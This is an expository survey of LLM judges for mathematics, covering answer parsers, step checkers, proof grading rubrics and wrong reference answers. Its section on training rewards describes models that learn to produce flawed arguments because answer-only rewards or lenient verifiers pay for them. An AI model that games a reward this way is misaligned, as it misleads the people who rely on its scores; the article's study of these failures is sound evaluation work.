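# LLM judges of mathematical reasoning: from checking calculations to adjudicating proofs

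## Answers, steps and proofs as things to check

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that can write answers to questions. An LLM judge reads a solution, from a person or another model, and returns a verdict or a mark. LLM judges are appealing mostly because they cost less than expert markers, who are scarce. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies judges on mathematics for another reason. A maths question usually has an answer that anyone can verify, which makes the judge's own mistakes visible, whereas the quality of a summary or a translation is partly a matter of taste.

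That works for the school and competition questions they used, but less well for proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, point out that a solution can reach the correct answer despite gaps or unjustified claims, and that many proof problems have no final answer to compare. In Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the grader has only an argument to mark, because contestants must prove that, for fixed positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d once the odd number n is large enough.

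### What a judge receives and returns

The candidate solution is the solution being marked. To help mark it, a judge may be given any of a reference answer (the known correct final answer), a reference solution (a known correct solution in full) and a marking scheme. A marking scheme, which many papers call a rubric, lists what earns or loses marks on a particular problem. Ospanov and colleagues ran judges with both a reference solution and a marking scheme, which they call the Full setting, and with neither, which they call the Blind setting.

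A reference answer constrains a grader more than a reference solution does. In the grading prompt of *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the reference answer is the only acceptable final answer, while the reference solution is "not necessarily the only valid solution". A proof that reaches the result by another route should therefore lose no marks for it. Marking schemes can make this difficult because they often derive from one official solution. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, a model writes the scheme by splitting the official solution into logically independent checkpoints, each worth a whole number of points.

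The usual scale runs from 0 to 7 and comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. The IMO gives partial credit for progress and full marks only for a complete, correct argument. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, a jury of team leaders approves the marking schemes. Each contestant's leaders and the host's coordinators then assess the script independently and decide the score together in a coordination session.

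Prompts for LLM judges borrow the scale but spell it out. The one in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes four marks:

| Mark | What the solution must look like |
|---|---|
| 7 | Complete, correct and fully rigorous |
| 6 | A sound core argument with minor calculation errors or small logical gaps; unjustified claims rule this mark out |
| 1 | Substantial progress of a kind that the problem's grading guidelines mention |
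| 0 | No substantial progress, or a fundamental flaw |

The distance between 6 and 1 is deliberate, and it makes one decision very expensive: whether a gap is small.

A judge can err by accepting a flawed solution (a false pass) or by rejecting a valid one (a false fail). An example of a false fail is rejecting a correct algebraic proof because the reference solution used calculus.

### A right answer without a proof

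A small example is the problem of finding the minimum of a² + b² for real numbers a and b with a + b = 2. One candidate solution is, in full, "by symmetry a = b = 1, so the minimum is 2".

Is the final answer right? Yes. The reference answer is 2, and a program that compares the two reports a match.

Each computed line is also true. The solution relies on 1 + 1 = 2 and 1² + 1² = 2, and any calculator confirms both.

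The argument doesn't prove the claim. Symmetry here means that swapping a and b changes neither the expression nor the condition, so if (a, b) gives the minimum, (b, a) does too. This doesn't require a and b to be equal, because the minimum can occur at two different points.

The quickest way to see the fault is to use the same move somewhere else. Minimise ab, where a and b are at least 0 and a + b = 2. This problem is just as symmetric, so the same sentence gives a = b = 1 and a minimum of 1. But a = 0 and b = 2 satisfy the conditions and give 0, and a product of two non-negative numbers can't go lower. The minimum is 0. (The value 1 is in fact the maximum.)

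A valid proof of the original claim is hardly longer. For any a and b,

a² + b² = (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2.

Since a + b = 2, the right-hand side is 2 + (a − b)²/2. A square is never negative, so a² + b² is at least 2 for every permitted pair, and it equals 2 exactly when a = b = 1. The symmetry solution evaluated the expression at one pair without showing that no other pair gives a smaller value.

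The flawed version is hard to catch because even its bad line is true, since the minimum of a² + b² does occur at a = b. A marker who checks only whether each statement is true will find no error. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof, which requires each statement either to be an axiom or to follow from an earlier statement A together with an earlier statement that A implies it. The symmetry solution fails this test because it needs the implication "if a problem is symmetric, its minimum is at a = b", to which the product ab is a counterexample.

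The solver could, however, have fixed the argument by adding one word, "convex". The point (1, 1) lies midway between (a, b) and (b, a), and a convex function is never larger at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends. The function a² + b² is convex and has the same value at both ends, so its value at (1, 1) is at most a² + b² for every permitted pair, which completes the proof. The 

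same argument fails for ab, which is not convex. A calculation can't show whether the solver had convexity in mind and left it out or believed the false general rule. Adjudication means deciding what the written argument establishes and how serious a gap is. Under the four marks above, the bare symmetry solution can't get a 6, since its central claim is unjustified, and it gets a 1 only if the guidelines credit finding the point (1, 1).

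People do write this solution. The olympiad coach Evan Chen, posting as vEnhance (2026), in *An example of a symmetric function with an asymmetric minimum*, ranks the symmetry claim as the second most common error in applications to the OTIS training programme, and reports that LLMs make it with "rage-inducing frequency". Chen's counterexample is

f(a, b) = (ab − 1)² + (a − 3)² + (b − 3)².

Setting a = b gives a smallest value of about 6.02, at a = b = ∛3. The true minimum is 6, at (1, 2) and (2, 1), since f can be rewritten as (ab − 2)² + (a + b − 3)² + 6. The bad argument therefore gives a slightly wrong answer for this function, and an exact comparison of answers would catch it. For a² + b², the same argument gives the right answer, so the comparison would miss the error. An olympiad wiki page, Art of Problem Solving's *Principle of Insufficient Reason*, even states as a principle that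 symmetric expressions are largest or smallest when the quantities are equal. Its entry under "Proof" reads "There is not a proof". No proof is possible because the principle is false in general. Chen's function, for example, has neither a maximum nor a minimum at a = b = ∛3, since its value rises when a and b increase together and falls when they move slightly apart.

### Benchmark scores

Most mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer, so they give the symmetry solution full credit. How much this inflates scores depends on how often models reach right answers by bad arguments. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on 200 olympiad-level inequalities. They turned each proof problem into one with a checkable answer (the best constant, or the correct sign between two expressions), then used one LLM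 judge to check the final answer and four to check the steps. The step judges looked for arithmetic errors, careless rounding, logical gaps, and general claims based on a few example values.

Across 29 models, 43.0% of final answers were right on average, but only 5.0% of solutions passed all five judges. Logical gaps were much more common than miscalculations, appearing in 85.0% of solutions compared with 6.8%. Grok 3 mini had the best answer score, 71.5%, but scored only 6.0% when its steps were also judged. Guessing explains part of the difference between answer and solution scores, since always choosing the most common option scored 26% where the task was to pick the sign.

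These figures call for some caution. They come from LLM judges, although the judges agreed well with human labels on a development set. The reasoning models also had a default limit of 10,000 tokens. OpenAI's o3 scored 21% overall under that limit and levelled off at around 31% when given more tokens. But *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), which used human graders, supports the same conclusion. Among o3's solutions with correct final answers, only 59.5% had valid proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had answer scores similar to o3's but markedly different proof rates, so answer scores did not rank the models correctly. Tools can widen the gap between answers and reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that models with access to computing tools got more answers right than the same models without them, but reasoned worse.

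All of those models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the gap has probably narrowed since. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier findings that the gap was around 16 percentage points and that it grew with model size. In its own tests, however, the gap shrank for the best and largest models. The 2025 percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, but they are still good evidence that answer scores and proof scores are separate measurements.

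### Training rewards

Overrating a bad argument misleads the readers of a benchmark, and in reinforcement learning it teaches the model to repeat the argument, because the model writes many solutions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard reward for mathematics as extracting the final answer and comparing it with the known value, a method it calls simple but brittle. The symmetry solution earns that reward in full, and the reward does not discourage the same move on ab. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) presents case studies of models reaching correct olympiad answers through flawed reasoning, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

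An obvious remedy is to have a judge read the argument and set the reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained an LLM to verify proofs, added a second check to reduce how often the verifier reported faults that did not exist, and used the resulting verifier to train the model that writes proofs. The weakness of this method is that when the verifier passes a flawed proof, the model is rewarded for writing it.

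Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, look for errors in its own solutions to olympiad problems. When it reported an error, the solution was wrong 95.8% of the time. But it caught only 12.5% of the wrong solutions, a false-pass rate (the share of flawed solutions that a judge accepts) of 87.5%. Of the solutions it accepted, 46.3% were wrong. Their figures imply that about half of all the solutions were wrong, so acceptance was almost no evidence that a solution was correct.

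Xu and colleagues respond by training only on the rejections and treating accepted solutions as unlabelled. This made little difference on the olympiad problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the 4B model solved 75.3%, against 74.4% under ordinary training with the same judge, and the 8B model did slightly worse than it did under ordinary training. The measurement is the more useful part of the paper here, but it covers only two small models grading their own solutions, and a strong judge may behave quite differently.

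### AI-written mathematics

Research mathematics usually has no reference answer to check a result against. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written articles with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that such a release overwhelms the human attention mathematics needs to check and absorb results. OpenAI says its models spent an average of three hours on each result, a figure Benjamin Friedman repeats in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians write about AI. Friedman accepts results that pass Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, but he considers this close to an appeal to authority and will not claim to know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof.

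Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising AI argument, and then reading it critically in person. The models' objections save time, but their agreement does not establish that the argument is correct. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public site where mathematicians can examine and correct AI-generated results.

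Papers written by people need the same scrutiny. Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) charts how often a search for counterexamples found faults in arXiv preprints. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Another 30.49% had an error that was simple to fix, and 27.9% had a statement that was literally false but whose intended meaning was clear. Among 137 papers from August and September, the share with major errors fell to 1.46%, or two papers. Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting, which may partly explain the drop. Sorting faults into these categories requires judging how much damage each one does, as with the missing word "convex".

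### The order of work

Someone with many solutions to mark does best to start with what a program can check, first comparing final answers with the reference answer, where there is one, and then testing individual steps by calculation. Solutions that pass these checks still need a reader, and the marker has to decide whether to ask a judge which of two solutions is right or what mark a single proof deserves. A proof grader needs a prompt, a reference solution and a marking scheme, and then a trial against expert marks, using agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa. The trial shows which mistakes the grader tends to make, and those mistakes determine whether several verdicts are better than one and when a person should step in. Proofs with no reference solution come last because most of these aids are unavailable for them.

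## Comparing a final answer with the reference answer

An answer parser is a program that finds the final answer in a candidate solution, turns it into a mathematical object and compares it with the reference answer. This is easy when both answers are whole numbers. Most other answers have several correct forms, and the parser has to accept all of them while rejecting numbers that are merely close.

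### How a parser compares two answers

For example, a problem may have the reference answer √2/2 and three candidate solutions that end in √2/2, 1/√2 and 0.7071. A typical parser takes up to five steps.

1. It extracts the answer. Prompts usually tell the model to put its answer in a LaTeX box, so the parser takes the contents of the last box.
2. It normalises the notation by removing spaces, dollar signs and sizing commands. If the two strings now match, as they do for √2/2, the parser accepts and stops.
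3. It parses what is left. A computer algebra system (software such as SymPy that manipulates and compares mathematical expressions) converts the string for 1/√2 into an operation, one divided by the square root of two.
4. It subtracts one answer from the other and simplifies. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/√2 by √2 gives √2/2, so the difference is 0 and the parser accepts.
5. If the difference doesn't simplify to 0, it evaluates both answers numerically and accepts them if they agree to within some tolerance.

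Only 0.7071 gets as far as step 5. It is about 0.0000068 less than √2/2, so a tolerance of 0.0001 accepts it and a tolerance of 0.000001 rejects it. The answer 0.7071 is correct if the question asked for four decimal places but not if it asked for the exact value, and a parser given only the two answers can't determine which was requested. The looser tolerance would also accept 70/99, which is about 0.000036 too small and can't be an exact form of the answer because √2/2 is irrational.

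When the answer contains a variable, step 5 substitutes numbers for it. This can prove that two polynomials are the same, because different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, so exact agreement at d + 1 points is enough. The test is less certain for other functions. The expressions √(x²) and x agree at every positive x and differ at every negative one, so a parser that samples only positive numbers will treat them as equal. If the problem says that x is positive, they are equal, but SymPy won't reduce their difference to 0 unless the code declares x positive.

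Better software can't make step 4 complete. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary expression equals 0 everywhere, even within a fairly ordinary class that includes sines, exponentials and absolute values. In practice, notation is usually the bigger obstacle, as with intervals.

Suppose the reference answer is (−∞, 2) and the candidate writes x < 2. The parser has to convert both into sets of real numbers and check that the sets are equal, since subtracting one answer from the other makes no sense. Testing random numbers is unreliable because (−∞, 2) and (−∞, 2] differ only at 2, which a random number will almost never hit. The notation is also ambiguous. (1, 2) could be an interval or a point in the plane, and the parser can tell which only from the question.

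Answers with several parts need a rule about order. If the reference is 3 ± √5, the parser should expand the sign and accept 3 + √5 and 3 − √5 in either order. If the reference is 4, 1, 1, meaning a = 4, b = 1, c = 1, the order matters. A parser that treats this answer as a set will merge the two 1s and accept a candidate that gives only 4 and 1.

### How often parsers reject right answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how many correct answers a widely used parser, Prime Verifier, rejected. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems, and the parser rejected about 226,000 of the answers. Two LLMs, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 mini, then compared each rejected answer with the reference. Both accepted 87,000 of them, which is 38.5% of the rejected answers and less than 9% of all the answers.

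The researchers read 200 of the recovered answers themselves and found one mistake, an answer with a missing component. This check covers only answers that both LLMs accepted, so the true share of false fails would be higher if either LLM rejected any right answers.

They sorted the false fails into seven classes, and the table gives one of their examples for each.

| Source of the difference | Reference answer | Candidate's answer |
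|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | 2:1 | 2/1 |
| Equivalent expressions | log 2 / (log 2 − log 3) | −ln 2 / (ln 3 − ln 2) |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Language differences were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. This is consistent with parsers generally handling algebra better than prose. Some rows are not clear mistakes, because a strict marker could reject 85.71 where the question called for 600/7. Xu and colleagues also list 1.3% against a reference of 1.27%. The 38.5% figure therefore depends partly on how much rounding one accepts.

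The result also depends on the parser. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined five parsers before using one to train a model. They discarded Prime Verifier early because it sometimes stalled, and the Qwen2.5 verifier because it lost information while parsing, such as the exponent in a boxed a². That fault can make a² fail against a reference of a² and pass against a reference of a. Of the remaining three, the original MATH verifier and DeepScaleR's verifier produced more false passes and more false fails than Math-Verify, an open-source parser from Hugging Face.

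They kept Math-Verify, although it could still go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with multiple answers. Their procedure first checks whether the two strings match directly and runs Math-Verify's fuller comparison only if they don't. They also had to put the reference answer in a box before parsing it, because the reference goes through the same error-prone software as the candidate answer, and parsing it without a box could change the expression.

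The choice of parser can change the conclusion of a study. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) scored models on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a standard grader and with Math-Verify. It counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The base version of Qwen3-14B led the version trained to follow instructions by 10.8 points under the standard grader and by 0.8 points under Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, the instruction-trained version led by 0.4 points under one grader and trailed by 0.4 under the other.

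A better parser does not necessarily accept more answers. Kimi-K2's scores fell by about five points under Math-Verify, from 94.2% to 88.6% for the instruction-trained version. The two programs mark different answers as right, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which program is mistaken. Leaderboards have the same problem. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes how Hugging Face re-scored its own leaderboard with the new parser and published updated rankings.

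In *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) show cases where the symbolic comparison in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, gives the wrong mark. They propose having an LLM compare the answers instead.

### Sending only the rejections to a judge

To save compute, an evaluation can keep the parser and use an LLM judge only for the answers that the parser rejects. This makes sense if the parser is usually right when it accepts an answer but often wrong when it rejects one. The judge gets the question, the reference answer and the candidate's answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. It doesn't have to solve the problem or read the argument.

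TinyV works this way. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to recognise false fails, and they call it only after Prime Verifier marks an answer wrong. This added 6% overhead in reinforcement learning and gave the model being trained more to learn from. With the training method they used, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same mark. Early in training, the parser marked every attempt wrong on 50% of problems, compared with 35% for the LLMs.

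The effect of TinyV on the final model varied by benchmark. On 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to parse, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7% after training with TinyV and 58.6% with the parser alone. With TinyV, its score was one point higher on the MATH benchmark and about a point lower on the AMC contest problems. Better answer checking seems to have helped mostly with the kinds of answers the parser used to reject.

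Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, used a stronger panel on harder questions. They gave 133 research-level problems to 15 models, with and without access to the computer algebra system SageMath, and collected 3,990 answers. Every model had to write its answer in a form that SymPy could parse, and SymPy compared multi-part answers one component at a time. It accepted 39.2% of the answers. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) voted on the rest. A person inspected 30% of those cases, and the human verdict took precedence.

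The panel of judges overturned 747 rejections, or 30.8% of those it reviewed. This raised the share of answers marked right from 39% to about 58%, so roughly a third of the answers marked right were credited by the judges. Nearly all recovered answers were equivalent to the reference but written in a different form. The judges were unanimous in 97.2% of cases, which is reassuring, although models that make the same mistake would also be unanimous.

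Depending on the configuration, between 23% and 44% of the credited answers received their credit from a judge, so Snopov and Magai warn that small gaps between models are fragile. They would prefer to replace the judges with a symbolic checker that handled more equivalent forms, which they think could recognize most of these answers and make the marking deterministic again.

A better judge would not catch the parser's false passes, because the judge sees only the answers the parser rejects. If a loose tolerance lets 70/99 through, or a dropped exponent turns a² into a, the wrong answer still passes. The second stage can only add passes, so it never lowers scores, and it reduces false fails while introducing some new false passes.

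### MathArena replaces its parser

MathArena used to guard against both errors in its final-answer benchmarks. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a SymPy parser, which prompted a model to restate any badly formatted answer, and an LLM judge that also assessed whether answers were correct. People reviewed every case where the two disagreed, which happened for fewer than 1% of answers.

That figure is very different from the 18.7% in Snopov and Magai's study, where the panel overruled SymPy on 747 of 3,990 answers. The two parsers faced different answers, and the MathArena team had reviewed its parser carefully during development and asked again when an answer was badly formatted. A parser can evidently work well if people keep maintaining it.

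As ArXivMath, MathArena's set of final-answer questions from recent research papers, got harder, its parser became brittle and needed more manual intervention. So in August 2026 the team replaced the parser with an LLM judge that compares each final answer with the reference and accepts equivalent expressions. In a test on all earlier versions of ArXivMath, the judge agreed with the ground-truth label on 99.65% of responses.

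If the labels are correct, that is 35 wrong marks per 10,000 responses. The August 2026 edition has 57 questions, so a model that answers each question once per run would receive, on average, about one wrong mark every five runs. Errors this rare matter only when two models are nearly tied.

An agreement rate combines false passes and false fails, but how bad 35 errors are depends on how many are of each kind. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 answers are right. The judge would reject 0.44% of the right answers if all 35 errors were false fails, or accept 1.75% of the wrong ones if all were false passes. Either rate would be good, and far better than any parser result above.

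There are two reasons to be slightly less confident than the number suggests. The back-test used earlier editions, but the change was made because newer answers are harder to compare. And if the labels come from the old procedure, they would contain any error that the parser and the old judge shared, since people checked only the cases where the two disagreed. Still, it would be surprising if the best models of late 2026 were bad at comparing two short expressions. That is much easier than grading a proof, so the result shouldn't be carried over to proofs.

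### When the reference answer is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the reference answer is correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the reference is wrong. The researchers collected 50 unpublished research-level calculations in theoretical physics from specialists and tested AI agents on them. Marking these answers poses the same problem as in mathematics, because many of them are formulas with several equivalent forms.

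They rewrote the questions so that the answers were numbers instead of formulas, which avoided using an LLM judge that would add its own errors. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into photons inside a material. The revised version fixes the strength of the interaction, the refractive index and the axion's speed, and asks for the rate at two particular masses. A program can check the two numbers against the reference answer, and a model is unlikely to guess them.

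This moved the difficulty into the wording of the questions but didn't remove all of it. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two prompts that didn't specify a convention, so more than one number was defensible. The grading key now allows for the conventions that came up. A third problem, which asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, could not easily be converted to one with a numerical answer.

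The more striking errors were in the reference answers. The researchers initially counted several too many failures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra, which finished with 49 of the 50 problems right when it had web access. With only 50 problems, each wrong reference answer lowers the score of a model that answers correctly by two percentage points.

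Even a perfect parser and a perfect judge of equivalence would have marked Astra wrong, because its answers did differ from the reference. The errors in the reference answers were found because a strong model disagreed with them and someone took the disagreement seriously. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the reference, there is no disagreement to notice. This could plausibly happen with this collection, since Chandra and colleagues say that some contributors used AI tools when they solved their problems.

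Large datasets don't have a specialist to check each answer, but some wrong reference answers are easy to find. He and colleagues extracted the answer again from each written reference solution and kept only the problems where it matched the listed answer. This catches copying errors but misses mistakes in the solution itself. In the TinyV study, the two LLMs that reviewed the parser's rejections also identified three questions with wrong reference answers. It seems sensible to ask a judge to report possible reference errors separately from its verdict. If it instead grades by its own assessment of the answer without reporting this, it is no longer comparing the answer with the reference, and its errors become much harder to trace.

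### Choosing between a parser and a judge

A parser is enough when the question allows only one form of answer, such as an integer or a decimal to a stated number of places. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination is the ideal case because its answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Question writers can often make harder material fit this format by fixing the values of the variables, as Chandra and colleagues did. The parser then costs almost nothing to run and gives the same mark every time.

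A judge becomes necessary when the answer contains words, conditions or arbitrary constants. For the equation tan x = 1, one candidate might write x = π/4 + πk and another x = −3π/4 + πn, where k and n can be any integers. Both describe the same set of solutions, but their difference, π + π(k − n), doesn't simplify to 0, and substituting random integers for k and n will usually give different values. A program could handle this case with a rule written for it, but the next case would need another rule. For research-level answers in 2026, using a judge and checking a sample of its verdicts by hand looks like a better use of time than writing these rules.

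Neither method checks whether the question makes sense. He and colleagues found problems in public training sets that lacked essential information, including one that reads, in full, "Which number is greater than 0.7". A model had still matched the stored answer at least once in 16 attempts, perhaps because it had trained on something similar or because the answer was easy to guess. Neither method checks the reasoning either, so both would accept the symmetry solution.

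## Checking steps by calculation and what it leaves unchecked

Comparing final answers does not check the steps that led to them. The method of checking steps that takes the least computation is a step checker, a program that extracts the equations from a solution and tests each one with a computer algebra system. It needs no reference answer or second model, and it can find a wrong sign in milliseconds. However, it can also accept every line of a solution that does not prove anything.

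### How a step checker works

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a step checker that runs while a model is still writing. It searches the text for completed equations and splits a chain such as a = b = c into two claims, a = b and b = c. It then discards equations that don't look like identities. One with a lone symbol on one side is probably a definition, and one whose two sides contain different symbols, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, is probably a condition to solve.

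SymPy handles the rest by comparing the two sides numerically, as an answer parser does, substituting sample values for any variables. The check has four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | What happened | What a marker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | The two sides agreed at every value tried | The equation is probably an identity, although agreement at sample values is not a proof |
| Fails | The two sides differed | The equation is wrong, unless the conditions of the problem make it true |
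| Not evaluable | SymPy could not compute one of the sides | Nothing |
| Timeout | The check took too long | Nothing |

The program interrupts the model only when a step fails the check. It then deletes anything the model wrote after the bad step, adds a note that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the two values that disagree, and lets the model carry on. It does this at most three times per question.

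Elimelech and colleagues tried this on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems of easy to intermediate difficulty, with five attempts per problem. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote only 6–7% more text.

For marking, the share of wrong answers that contain a failed equation matters more. When the models worked without interruption, this share ranged from 22% to 72%, depending on the model. For the model with the lowest share, the checker therefore found no failed equation in 78% of wrong answers, even though the problems consist largely of algebra.

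An answer can be right even if one of its equations fails the check. The checker found a failed equation in a little over half of Qwen3-30B's uninterrupted answers, but only 37.6% of all the uninterrupted answers were wrong. Even if the checker caught 72% of the wrong answers, those would make up just 27% of the total, so about half of the answers with a failed equation must have been right. In some of these, the model presumably corrected its mistake. In others, the checker probably flagged a correct equation.

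False alarms happen because the program tests each equation without applying the problem's conditions. For example, if a problem asks for the minimum of a² + b² when a + b = 2, a solver might write a² + b² = 4 − 2ab, which follows from squaring the condition. If SymPy tests this equation with a = 1 and b = 2, which don't satisfy the condition, it gets 5 on one side and 0 on the other and reports a failure. Substituting b = 2 − a first would fix this, since both sides become 2a² − 4a + 4, but that requires working out from the prose which conditions apply at that line.

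The program rejects a correct line from a valid proof but finds no error in the invalid symmetry solution to the same problem. That solution, "By symmetry a = b = 1, so the minimum is 2", contains the equations a = b and b = 1, and the program skips both as definitions.

### A verification system that lowered the score

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) built a system around the model deepseek-chat. The model splits a problem into parts and solves them, a SymPy verifier checks the results, and the model combines them into a final answer. The verifier runs nine kinds of check and passed all 42 of its unit tests. On a set of 20 problems, the full system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 each time.

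The plain model had already scored 20 out of 20, so the experiment could not have shown an improvement, but that doesn't explain why the system did worse. Yin attributes the variation mainly to how the problems were split into subproblems. The model sometimes gave the verifier the wrong subproblem, and the verifier cannot check whether a subproblem is the right one to solve. The final answer could also change when the model combined the parts, after the step checks had finished.

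The verifier caught some real errors. In one problem, the model gave a discriminant as 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4, then corrected it on the next attempt. In another, the final answer had become [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1], an error that only a check on the final answer could find.

A missed solution was harder to detect. The problem asked for the values of a that make the maximum of a function on [0, 2] equal to 3, and the system answered a = 2. The full answer was a = 0 or a = 2. One function with these solutions is (x − a)² − 1, which reaches 3 at x = 0 when a = 2, and at x = 2 when a = 0. Substituting a = 2 confirms that it works, so the check passes without revealing that a = 0 is missing. A checker can detect the omission by having SymPy solve the equation and comparing its full set of solutions with the candidate's. This requires an equation that SymPy can solve completely, such as a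 polynomial equation of low degree.

Three correctly detected errors don't show that the verifier was worth using, because Yin tested one model on 20 problems and did not measure false alarms. The result is compatible with the gains that Elimelech and colleagues found, because their models were weaker and made many slips that a checker could detect. For someone marking solutions, it is safer to test the equations as the solver wrote them, since a model that first rewrites the solution into subproblems can introduce its own errors.

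### True calculations under a false claim

A candidate solution claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards, and supports this by listing the values from n = 0 to n = 39 (41, 43, 47, 53 and so on, up to 1601). All forty values are correct and prime. But the claim is false, because at n = 40 the expression is 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41².

A program that tried more values would have found this quickly, since every positive multiple of 41 gives a value divisible by 41. But trying values can't prove a claim about all n, only refute it, because the next value might be an exception. If the solution had claimed only that the expression is prime for n from 0 to 39, the same forty lines would have been a complete proof. The step checker can't distinguish these two solutions because it checks only the calculations, which are identical, and not the claim they are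 meant to support.

The same thing can happen in several ways. Every calculation in this table is correct.

| What the solution lacks | Calculation | Conclusion drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A case | (2k)² + 2k = 2(2k² + k) | n² + n is even for every n. This is true, but the solution covers only even n. |
| A proof of a lemma | 2³⁴⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341 | This follows from Fermat's little theorem "because 341 is prime". In fact 341 = 11 × 31. |
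| The converse | (8k)² = 8 × 8k² | If 8 divides n², then 8 divides n. This is false for n = 4. |
| A reason for a = b | 1² + 1² = 2 | By symmetry, 2 is the minimum of a² + b² when a + b = 2. |
| A solution | 2³ = 4 × 2 and (−2)³ = 4 × (−2) | The solutions of x³ = 4x are 2 and −2. The solution x = 0 is missing. |

The lemma is a particularly awkward case because 2³⁴⁰ really does leave remainder 1 when divided by 341. (2¹⁰ is 1024, which is 3 × 341 + 1, and 2³⁴⁰ is a power of 2¹⁰.) By Fermat's theorem, 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by an odd prime p. The theorem doesn't apply to 341, which isn't prime, but its formula happens to give the right remainder.

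A program could settle the unchecked point in some of these rows, for example by testing whether 341 is prime or by solving x³ = 4x. But first someone has to notice that the argument depends on that point and put it in a form the program can run.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a language model, which breaks a proof into small moves and writes down what each move has to establish. For example, a case split has to cover every case, and a goal that replaces an earlier one has to imply it. The system sends purely numerical claims to SymPy and the others to the proof assistant Lean. It uses Lean's result only if the formal statement still means what the solver wrote.

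A formal proof can be valid without showing that the solution's own reasoning is sound. If a solution derives b from a and then c from b, a strong prover may get from a to c by a different route, which doesn't show that either of the solver's steps is sound. Wang and colleagues therefore check one small step at a time.

A model that can prove most individual steps may still fail to prove a whole argument. *ProofGap* (2026) takes individual gaps from written solutions to calculus exercises and has models formally prove either the gap or the whole exercise. With eight attempts, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 87.9% of the gaps, but only 21.4% and 13.9% of the exercises, respectively. Length alone could account for much of this difference, since a model with an 87.9% chance of proving each of twelve independent gaps would prove all twelve about 21% of the time. For the same reason,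 a judge that assesses 88% of steps correctly will often make at least one mistake in a long proof.

### Right answers with bad arguments in 2025

People have to read the solutions to find out how often those with right answers have gaps like these. In *Right Is Not Enough*, mathematics graduate students read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, including 146 to problems with a final answer. The final answer was right in 117 of these, and the students judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of the 117.

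| Source of problems | Right answers | Share of those soundly argued |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 of 59 | 53.8% |
| IMO | 13 of 31 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public training set | 52 of 56 | 57.7% |
| All | 117 of 146 | 49.6% |

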